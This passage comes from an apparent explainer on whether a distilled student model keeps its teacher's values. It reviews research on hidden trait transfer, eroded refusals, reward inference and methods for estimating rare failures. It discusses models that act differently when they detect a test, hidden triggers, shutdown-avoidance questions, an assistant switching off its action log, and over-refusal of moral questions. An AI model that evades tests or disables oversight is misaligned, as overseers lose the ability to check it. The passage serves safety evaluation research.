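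The study then trained new students on the same answers but left the divergence tokens out of the loss. The gap fell from 23.5 points to 9.5 in Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 in Qwen2.5. Leaving out the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect on the Qwen2.5 gap and slightly widened the Granite gap. Accuracy on science questions did not change significantly. A small share of the text therefore accounted for much, but not all, of the disposition's transfer. In earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues on lists of numbers, leaving out divergence tokens had removed most of the transfer.

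This method would be hard for the company to use because finding divergence tokens requires a second teacher that differs from the first in the disposition of interest. The company has only one teacher, and the client is worried about dispositions that nobody has identified.

Two other remedies also failed to remove the teacher's influence. When a different model rewrote the answers in its own words, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one, in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. Further training after distillation, on pairs of better and worse replies to safety-related prompts, made students more harm-avoiding, but the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the student of the unmodified teacher.

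A teacher's disposition can therefore affect how the student behaves in situations that the distillation data never covered, and this can help the company. If the teacher is careful with passwords, the student may pick up some of that care from the teacher's answers about invoices. But the engineers could read all 100,000 answers and still not know whether it had.

### Which dispositions arrive, and how strongly

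A student may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 favorite colors, cities or animals, then measured how much each of the 30 candidates gained in the student. In 75.3 percent of 900 cases, another candidate gained more than the teacher's favorite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than its probability of "emerald".

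With 29 other candidates, the teacher's own trait would rank first by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so ranking first in about a quarter of cases is still clear evidence of transfer. The top candidate was often closely related to the teacher's trait, and in 56.4 percent of cases a candidate from the same group, such as another shade of the same hue, ranked above the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong found similar groupings in five models, and with random tokens and chemical symbols as well as numbers.

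These groupings bear on a dispute about whether the hidden signal has any meaning. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue that the signal comes from arbitrary quirks in the weights that the teacher and student share. When they added random noise to a model's weights before making both the teacher and the student from it, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations carried the preference. On their account, two similar traits, such as a love of lions and a love of tigers, need not produce similar numbers.

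Zhao and Zhong's results count against the strongest version of that claim, since related traits tended to produce related effects. The claim and these results could both be partly right if quirks determine which numbers a trait favors and related traits share some of those quirks. The teacher and student were copies of one model in all these experiments, so the results don't explain how traits pass between unrelated models.

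The amount of transfer can also change abruptly. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by subtracting a steering vector from its internal activity, and did this at several strengths. Each weakened teacher answered harmless prompts, and a student from the same base model trained on the answers. The study's transfer ratio is

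(student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (weakened teacher's compliance − original teacher's compliance),

where compliance is the share of 100 harmful requests that a model answers. At the greatest strength, a Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92 percent of the requests and its student with 60 percent. The original teacher complied with 4 percent and the control student with 6, so the ratio was 54/88, or 0.61.

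Qwen2.5 students became steadily less safe as their teachers did, but Llama-2 students hardly changed until the teacher was badly compromised. A Llama teacher that complied with 45 percent of harmful requests produced a student that complied with 5 percent, against 2 percent for the control. A teacher that complied with 94 percent produced a student that complied with 25 percent. These figures are rough because the test used only 100 requests, but the jump is too large to be chance. Someone who tested only students of mildly compromised Llama teachers would have concluded that harmless data were safe to train on.

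### What ordinary distillation does to safety behavior

Researchers implanted the dispositions of the teachers discussed so far. Distillation can also change a student's safety behavior when the teacher is an ordinary model with its own safety training.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones from the same families, using a public collection of harmless instructions. The smaller models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, but most complied more often after distillation. The Gemma student's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0 to 51.4 percent when the training text included the usual markers that separate a user's turn from an assistant's, and to only 19.2 percent without them. The instructions and answers were the same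 in both cases, so formatting alone can affect how much of a disposition remains after distillation.

The loss of refusals did not necessarily come from the teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the same Gemma student on the collection's own answers, with the markers but no teacher, its compliance rose to 53.2 percent, slightly more than with distillation. But the Llama student complied with more HarmBench requests after distillation (39.8 percent) than after plain fine-tuning (22.5 percent). Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's use of the markers. Their Gemma results fit this explanation poorly, because compliance stayed below 20 percent when only the student or only the teacher used the markers, and rose sharply only when both did.

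Refusal is also only one part of a model's behavior. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from strong reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-following models of similar size. On neutral prompts, the distilled models' toxicity was close to the baseline, at 20.3 percent compared with 17.7 percent. Stereotypes appeared in 10.5 percent of their responses, compared with 4.9 percent for the baseline models. They also refused to judge 32 percent of simple moral questions, compared with 0.5 percent for the baseline. The distilled models were better at protecting personal data, revealing it 49.7 percent of the time when earlier examples in the prompt encouraged them to, compared with 96.5 percent for the baseline.

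An overall measure of change would not have predicted this pattern. Kini and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between one distilled model and its baseline on several kinds of prompt, and suggest that larger divergences tend to accompany larger losses of trustworthiness. The divergence was about 357 on neutral toxicity prompts and about 27 on neutral moral questions. Yet across the distilled models, toxicity changed less than any other behavior, while refusals of moral questions increased about sixtyfold.

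The comparison shows how distilled models differ from a baseline model, but not which differences they inherited, because it didn't include the teacher. A rise in stereotyping could mean that the student copied its teacher's bias, or that training on long chains of reasoning weakened a restraint the student already had. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the teacher on the same prompts.

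## Do matching outputs show matching values?

Suppose the student gave the same output as the teacher on every possible input. No test could confirm this, but it would remove the problem of limited support, because the inputs would include every version of the password scenario. The client could still doubt that the student has the teacher's values, for two reasons. First, different goals can produce the same behavior. Second, two models that behave identically now may behave differently after further training, and the client plans to fine-tune the student on its own letters.

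### Inferring a reward from behavior

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns to collect as much *reward* as possible. The *reward function* represents the program's goal by assigning a number, the reward, to each action in each situation. The program's *policy* is the rule that gives its action in every situation. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a researcher observes a policy and tries to find the reward function that explains it.

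Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and treats the fact that there are many as a key difficulty. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Some of the other alternatives are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which doesn't change which actions are better than others.

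Researchers can rule out the zero reward by assuming that the agent chooses better actions more often but not always, since an agent with nothing to gain would then act at random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even under this kind of assumption, behavior determines the reward only up to a *potential*, which is a number Φ(s) for each situation s. If a reward r fits the behavior, then so does

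r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the situation that follows action a, and E is the average over the possible values of s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor* β, a number below 1.

Suppose β is 0.9, and r gives an assistant −1 for switching off the log of its actions and 0 for everything else. Let Φ be 10 while the log is off and 0 while it is on. Under r′, switching off the log earns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Each later step with the log off earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and after discounting these steps add up to −(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9. The total is 8 − 9 = −1, the same as under r. An assistant that maximizes either reward therefore leaves the log on, although someone who read r′ might think the assistant liked switching it off.

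The two rewards can lead to different behavior in other environments. Suppose the company disables the switch, so that pressing it does nothing, but r′ still gives 8 points for each press. An assistant that maximizes r′ will press the switch at every step, while one that maximizes r never will. A different discount factor can also make their behavior differ. If β is 0.5 and r′ stays the same, the later losses add up to only 1, so an assistant that maximizes r′ gains 7 by switching off the log.

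Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed how to use such differences to identify a reward. They proved that if an agent chooses better actions more often but not always, observing how it acts on the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. Without such variety, more data may not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons between pairs of behaviors. They also analyze how much this ambiguity matters for different uses of the reward. In the example, r and r′ are interchangeable for training an assistant with a working switch, but not for predicting what it would do if the switch were disabled.

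If the teacher and student matched on every input, they would match on texts where the switch is disabled as well as texts where it works. A teacher that maximized r and a student that maximized r′ would give different outputs when the switch is disabled, so a full match would rule out this combination. But this only follows if both models are good at pursuing their rewards.

### Any goal fits some way of pursuing it

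People make systematic mistakes, and a language model might too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies what an observer can infer about an agent without knowing how rational it is. The paper describes an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) is the agent's policy. The paper assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, so more observations could not help.

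Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

Suppose an assistant that finds a password can only report it or use it, and it always reports it. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| How the assistant chooses | Reward for reporting | Reward for using the password | What it does |
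|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Reports |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Reports |
| Reports whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Reports |

The assistant might value reporting, value using the password but always act against its own goal, or follow a rule without having a goal. Testing it in more situations would not separate these explanations, because we can extend each one to fit any new behavior. A test with a disabled switch could distinguish r from r′ only because we assumed that the assistant maximized its reward.

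The choice of explanation matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. Suppose the company built a new system to maximize whatever reward the assistant has. If the assistant values reporting passwords, the new system should report them, but if the assistant values using them and acts against its own goal, the new system should use them. A wrong choice yields a reward of −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 in both cases, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

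### Does simplicity pick out the intended goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not justify rejecting the idea that the assistant always acts against its own goal. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity. Most people would reject the idea, perhaps because it seems needlessly complicated.

Their argument has two parts. The first shows that some trivial pairs have programs nearly as short as the shortest program for any pair that fits. Suppose the shortest fitting pair takes a million bits. A program can run that pair to obtain the policy, then combine a reward of zero with a planner that always returns that policy. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the trivial pair takes at most 1,000,050 bits. A similar program combines a planner that takes the highest-rewarded action with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for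 everything else. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds only a few instructions, so every pair has an opposite of about the same length.

This part depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which these constructions are short. They acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the intended pair is shorter than all the others.

A preference for simplicity can still favor one pair over another that is only slightly longer. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability and reversing the signs takes 10 bits, the reversed pair is 1,024 times less probable than the original. So if the intended pair were the shortest description of the behavior, a preference for simplicity would favor it.

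Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore depends on its second claim, that the intended pair, which matches human judgments about what an agent wants and where it goes wrong, is considerably longer than the trivial ones. The intended pair would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would need to explain such differences. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and one person may change their mind about it. The policy does not settle these disagreements, so Armstrong and Mindermann think the intended pair contains a lot of information that the policy lacks.

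They call this claim a conjecture, and there is room to doubt it. A planner-goal pair can contain a lot of information and still be the shortest way to generate a policy. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe may together be the shortest description of everything that happens, although they also tell us what would have happened in other circumstances. Similarly, if a mind works by applying a planner to a goal, the shortest description of its behavior might include both. But a person or a neural network may not work like this. The shortest description of a language model's behavior might consist of its architecture, training data and training procedure, with no separate part that we could label its goal.

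The theorem about rewards and planners holds even if the conjecture is false, so inferring a goal requires some assumption about how the agent pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. They point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, which suggests that people already share some of these assumptions. The client may reasonably assume that the assistant doesn't systematically act against its own goal, but even a complete record of its outputs would not establish this.

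### Is the best-fitting model the right one?

In practice, researchers usually compare a short list of candidate explanations and keep the one that best predicts the behavior. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this method finds the right explanation when it is on the list.

They used 20 neural networks that process images, which researchers compare as possible models of human vision. In the task, a person sees three photographs and picks the odd one out. For each network, they found the two photographs that produced the most similar internal activity and treated the third as the network's choice. They first fitted a *linear transformation*, which reweights and mixes the features in that activity, to make each network's choices match 4.5 million human judgments as closely as possible. They also added enough randomness to make each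 network's choices as variable as people's.

Then they used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices and tried to identify that network from the choices. They fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch, including the one that had generated them, and checked which predicted new choices best. They repeated this 30 times for each of the 20 generating networks at each amount of data, with different random samples of photographs. Guessing would have identified the right network 5 percent of the time.

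With a few thousand choices, the network that had generated them fit them best less than 20 percent of the time. With 100,000, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of smaller experiments, it still fit best less than half the time. The success rate leveled off below 80 percent, even with 4.2 million choices. When Avitan and Golan added ten more candidate networks, it leveled off near 70 percent. The best-fitting network had the same broad type of architecture (convolutional or Transformer) as the network that generated the choices only about 70 percent of the time.

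A network can be worse than another at predicting its own choices because each network has to relearn its linear transformation from a limited number of noisy choices. The other network may already be close to the fitted version of the first and need less adjustment. Avitan and Golan found that networks whose internal activity had changed most in the original fit to human judgments were harder to identify. A version of OpenAI's CLIP was repeatedly the best predictor of choices that other networks had generated.

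Allowing less adjustment made the right network easier to identify but made the networks worse at predicting human choices. Avitan and Golan compare their experiment to distillation, with the generating network as the teacher and the 20 candidates as students. Training can change a student far more than a linear transformation can, so a close match is probably weaker evidence of a shared mechanism in distillation than in their experiment.

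The experiment shows that an observer with millions of examples can pick the wrong explanation even from a list of only 20. When researchers compare networks with real people, the right explanation may not be on the list. The experiment concerns how networks represent photographs, not what they value. Its data were also finite and noisy, so it does not show what would happen if two networks agreed on every input.

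### The same function can respond differently to training

The client can worry about fine-tuning without settling what the student's goals are. Training changes a model's weights, and two models that compute the same function can have different weights.

Consider a network with two weights whose output is

f(x) = w₁·w₂·x.

One copy has the weights (1, 1) and another has (10, 0.1). Both compute f(x) = x, so they agree on every input. Now train each of them on a single example with input 1 and target y = 2, using the loss ½(f − y)². Gradient descent changes w₁ by η(y − f)w₂ and w₂ by η(y − f)w₁, where η is the step size. Both copies start with f(1) = 1, so y − f is 1. With a step size of 0.1:

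- The weights (1, 1) become (1.1, 1.1), and f(1) becomes 1.21.
- The weights (10, 0.1) become (10.01, 1.1), and f(1) becomes 11.01.

One copy moves a fifth of the way to the target, while the other overshoots it by 9. The change in output is roughly η(y − f)(w₁² + w₂²), and w₁² + w₂² is 2 for one copy and about 100 for the other. The two copies had identical outputs before training, so nobody could have learned of this difference from those outputs.

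With small enough steps, both copies of this network would reach f(x) = 2x and their outputs would match again, but in a slightly larger network they may not. Suppose a network has a letter output a·b and a password output a·c, which share the weight a. With the weights (a, b, c) at (1, 1, 1) or at (10, 0.1, 0.1), both outputs equal 1. If we then train only the letter output toward 2, in very small steps, the network that starts from (1, 1, 1) ends with a at about 1.41, which raises its password output to about 1.41 as well. In the network that starts from (10, 0.1, 0.1), almost all the change happens in b, and the password output stays at about 1.00. The two networks had identical outputs before training, and both fit the new letter target exactly afterward, but their password outputs now differ.

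Methods that recover a network's weights from its outputs don't necessarily remove this difference. For ReLU networks, they determine the weights into a unit only up to a scale factor, and the two starting points in each of these examples differ by exactly such a factor. (By contrast, renumbering a network's units leaves its response to ordinary gradient descent unchanged.)

In their third case study, Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its function. Training the larger network in the ordinary way produced a different solution with the same pretraining loss. After fine-tuning, the two solutions differed in accuracy by 10 percent. They may have computed different functions even before fine-tuning, since models with equal loss can have different outputs, but the later difference in accuracy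 could not be predicted from their loss.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with two students of the same teacher, a language model with 100 million parameters trained only on English text. One student had previously trained on both English and Korean, while the other started from random weights. Lee and colleagues trained both students to match the teacher's output probabilities on English and Korean text until the distillation loss was close to zero. By this measure, both students were about as bad at Korean as the teacher.

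Then they trained all three models on Korean. The student that had once known Korean quickly relearned it, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as fast as the teacher. The same thing happened in an arithmetic experiment, where the teacher had never learned multiplication or division. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried.

These experiments involve abilities, not values, and the students matched their teachers only on text from certain sources. They still show that even after a student's outputs match its teacher's, the student's history can affect how it responds to further training. If the company starts its student from an existing model, that model's tendencies could remain in the weights without showing in the outputs. Starting from random weights seems to reduce this risk, though it costs more. When Lee and colleagues suppressed an ability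 in a model and then distilled that model into a randomly initialized student, the student usually relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), Bakman and colleagues prove that when a model has more weights than its observed behavior determines, good answers to a fixed set of queries do not guarantee good answers after further training, even if the training update is harmless. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely ordinary distillation is to produce a model prone to it.

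### If values are just dispositions

Someone who thinks values are nothing more than dispositions to behave has a good reply to the argument about goals. On this view, the three explanations of why the assistant reports passwords all describe the same values, because the assistant would behave the same way in every situation under each of them. A student that matched the teacher on every input would have the same dispositions, and therefore the same values. The only remaining doubt would be whether the tested inputs are a good guide to the untested ones.

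The same reply applies to models that behave differently when they detect a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no test based on behavior alone can uniquely identify a model's values when the evaluator sees only finitely many interactions, models can respond to signs of being tested, and some models with different values behave identically in those interactions but differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro describes this as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. A match on every input would violate the theorem's assumptions, because it would cover situations both with and without signs of a test. The theorem therefore gives the client reason to worry about untested inputs, but no further reason to doubt a complete match.

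For a *frozen* model, one whose weights nobody will change, the reply is enough for practical purposes. The student affects the client's business only through its outputs. If the student and the teacher have the same tools, the same settings, and the same output probabilities on every input, replacing one with the other will not change the chance that the model reports a password or switches off a log. The two models might still have different goals, but that would make no difference to how the student handles the client's documents.

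The reply is not enough if someone will train the model again, because the function describes what the model does with its present weights, and fine-tuning changes them. Other changes to the weights, such as the rounding engineers often do to save memory, can cause the same problem. Rounding (1, 1) to whole numbers changes nothing, but rounding (10, 0.1) gives (10, 0), so a network that returned x now returns 0 for every input.

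Someone who holds the dispositional view could respond by counting a model's tendency to change under training as one of its dispositions. That is consistent, but then two models can match on every input and still have different dispositions. The copies with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), for example, have the same outputs but would change differently under training.

Much therefore depends on how the client uses its letters. If it puts a hundred of them in the prompt, they are part of the input, so two models with the same function will respond identically. If it fine-tunes the student on them, the student's weights change, and the earlier match with the teacher no longer determines what the student will do when it finds a password.

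## What evidence besides matching outputs can narrow the gap?

Besides comparing outputs on the company's recorded prompts, the engineers can write new prompts, train more students and examine what happens inside the networks. They can also keep the teacher running for prompts that the student may not handle well. Each of these can support a conclusion about untested inputs only with an assumption, which the engineers should be able to state.

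### Prompts that the engineers write

The most direct check is to write out the password scenario, give it to both models and compare what they do, since the logs don't include the teacher's answer to it.

One reply to one wording is weak evidence, though. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of the requests. They also had another model reword the requests without trying to make harmful replies more likely. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million with the original wording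 to 19 percent with the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

The engineers should therefore generate many versions of the scenario, in different languages and at different points in a batch of invoices. By the earlier calculation, finding no disagreement in 300 randomly chosen versions would put an upper bound of 1 percent on the disagreement rate across everything the generator would write. The bound extends to real cases only if they resemble the generated ones. That assumption fails if nobody anticipated the kind of situation that eventually occurs, or if a model recognizes a staged scenario and behaves differently in a real one.

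Tests based on real conversations are less artificial than staged ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes taking the openings of past conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. The developer can then estimate before release how often the model will misbehave, and later compare that estimate with the rate users encounter. A wrong forecast would be a sign that the new prompts differ from the old ones. But conversations recorded before the assistant could access files can't be used to test how the model handles a password it finds in one.

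A lookup table containing only the teacher's answers to the test prompts would also pass any of these tests, as would a program that recognized those prompts and did something different everywhere else. We are confident that the student is neither because we know how engineers build networks, but the scores alone don't justify that confidence. Testing is still worthwhile, but this is a reason to write the assumption down next to the result. The client can then examine an assumption such as "The student treats generated and real scenarios alike," and later evidence can refute it. People who disagree about whether a test is reassuring often accept the same scores but differ over an unstated assumption.

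### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Sometimes the engineers can describe a suitable distribution of prompts, but the failure is too rare to find by sampling from it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways of estimating how often a random prompt would make a given token the model's top-ranked next token. They used Transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial distributions of prompts, in which each token is drawn independently. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with about 4.3 billion samples per distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

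One approach is *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x in the original distribution, and let q(x) be its probability in a second distribution that makes the failure more common. Then

P(failure) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The engineers sample prompts from q and weight each failure by p(x)/q(x). Suppose 10 out of 100 prompts from q cause failures, and each of those prompts is 100,000 times less likely under p. The estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million, from only 100 samples.

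The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses the network's internal activity and doesn't require finding any failures. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the activity on each prompt into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no failures among the rarest targets and estimated their probability as zero. Activation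 extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu's own method starts with samples of typical internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the estimated probability of the token is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This method was less biased than Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. Parulekar and Liu's method also relies on a fitted distribution of internal activity, and some of the activity it samples may not correspond to any real text. They describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence that does not certify safety.

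The difference between searching for failures and extrapolating matters to the company if the student has a hidden trigger, like the combination lock described earlier. Importance sampling would probably miss the combination and return an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but one can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any samples, by tracking approximate statistics of its activity from layer to layer. Their method did especially well on rare events, and they used it to distill one small network into another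 of a different width. But these networks had random, untrained weights and bell-curve inputs, which is very different from a language model reading invoices.

Angell and colleagues estimate a different probability, the chance of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They use a steering vector to make a less safe copy of the model, sample replies from the copy, and reweight them. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The company could do the same because it has the student's weights, but it would also need a reliable automatic way to judge which replies are harmful.

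All these estimates are relative to a stated distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing one wide enough to give some probability to any input that could occur in deployment. Inputs that would otherwise have zero probability would then become rare inputs, which Wu and Hilton's methods address. Their experiments didn't test such distributions, and for a language model someone would first have to specify one.

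### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how a model will behave over many more prompts. They define each prompt's risk as the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. Some prompts have a higher risk than others even if no sampled reply shows the behavior. The prediction is based on how the highest risk grows with the number of prompts.

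Jones and colleagues convert each risk p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the riskiest prompts, the score that one prompt in n exceeds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third each time n grows tenfold. The forecast is then that one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above about 0.2 percent, and one in 100,000 has a risk above about 1.7 percent.

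They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 90,000 prompts to simulate deployment. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

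In another experiment, they varied a model's instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test had made the unwanted answer the more likely one. Developers most need forecasts in these cases.

The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test. A student that behaves differently only after one particular five-token phrase would violate this assumption, and the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary prompts would not reveal this behavior. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues study changes in the number of prompts and leave changes in the kind of prompt to later work. Their forecasts could therefore help the company if password scenarios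 are rare in its logs, but not if the logs could never contain them.

Later work has improved parts of the method without removing these assumptions. Angell and colleagues replaced its rough measures of risk with their own estimates, and used 30 percent of a collection of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so both parts almost certainly contained versions of the same requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to make their rare failures, such as revealing a password in a test game, easier to forecast. According to the paper, this training doesn't require test and deployment tasks to share a distribution, but the paper keeps that assumption to match the earlier setup.

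### Training the student again

The engineers can also train 20 students with different random seeds and compare them on many unfamiliar prompts. They don't need the teacher's answers, so they can use any text they can collect as prompts.

If two students give different yes-or-no answers to a prompt, at least one of them differs from the teacher. So if pairs of students disagree on 10 percent of the prompts on average, the students must differ from the teacher on at least 5 percent on average. Disagreement also proves that the data and the training recipe together did not determine the answer, as happened with the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues. The engineers can't check every unfamiliar prompt, but disagreement gives them a good way to choose which ones to run on the teacher.

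Agreement between students proves much less, because students trained with the same recipe can share the same bias. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes networks that classify strings of parentheses, trained on data that fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. Every one-layer network trained with a penalty on large weights followed the counting rule on unfamiliar strings, whatever its seed. Deeper networks could learn either rule from the same data. If the teacher had followed the nesting rule, 20 one-layer students trained with that penalty would have agreed with each other on unfamiliar strings but disagreed with the teacher.

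With a further assumption, we can estimate accuracy from agreement. In 2021, Yiding Jiang and colleagues found that two image classifiers trained with different seeds disagreed about as often as either made mistakes on new images from the same source. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the set of classifiers is *calibrated*, which roughly means that answers chosen by 80 percent of the classifiers are right 80 percent of the time. The company can check calibration on invoices, but models that are calibrated on invoices may not be calibrated on passwords.

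The engineers can weaken a shared bias by varying other things besides the seed, such as the students' architecture and size. They should also vary the base model, since students that start from the same one inherit the same tendencies. Twenty full training runs would be expensive, so the company might have to use smaller students, which may not behave like the one it plans to deploy.

### Looking inside the network

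*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tests whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs can show which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. The study used 270 Transformers trained on the parentheses task. In a Transformer, *attention heads* determine how much weight each token receives. A string breaks the nesting rule if, at some point, more parentheses have closed than opened. The study counted a head as hierarchical if it treated such points differently from the rest of the string on at least 80 percent of the relevant familiar strings.

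Networks with at least one hierarchical head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. One-layer networks had no such heads and never followed the rule. Knowing whether a network had these heads helped predict whether it would follow the rule, beyond what its size and training settings already showed. The study found a similar pattern in 79 networks that turn English statements into questions by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause.

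The prediction worked even though many of these heads did not produce the behavior. When all the heads in a network were made to spread their attention evenly, some networks followed the nesting rule less often, but networks with the most common type of hierarchical head followed it more often. That type of head was associated with the rule even though it made networks less likely to follow it.

Other results from the same experiments show why familiar inputs can mislead someone who studies a network's parts. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. About 23 percent of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings were not hierarchical on unfamiliar ones. Some one-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, a rule they clearly didn't use on familiar strings. The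 study suggests they learned this rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only on the kind of strings they trained on.

Evidence also supports studying the causes of a model's behavior. The same study describes work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that internal features that causally affected behavior on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar ones better than other features did. It also describes how Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a model's attention patterns on a counting task to predict a specific way to mislead it, then confirmed the prediction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretations should make such predictions. In its example, a translation model may respond to gender directly or use a person's profession as a substitute. Repeating the analysis supports both explanations, and researchers can decide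 between them only by testing their different predictions about unfamiliar sentences.

To use this evidence, the company has to assume that a link between internal activity and behavior found in other models also holds in its student. To establish that link, researchers need a set of models whose behavior on unfamiliar inputs they can check. The parentheses study had hundreds of small networks and two known rules to choose between. Larger models lack both advantages, according to the study. The company also changed architectures, and a Mamba network doesn't have ordinary attention heads, so the engineers would have to find a different internal sign, perhaps by training many small Mamba students and testing how each handles passwords.

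### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

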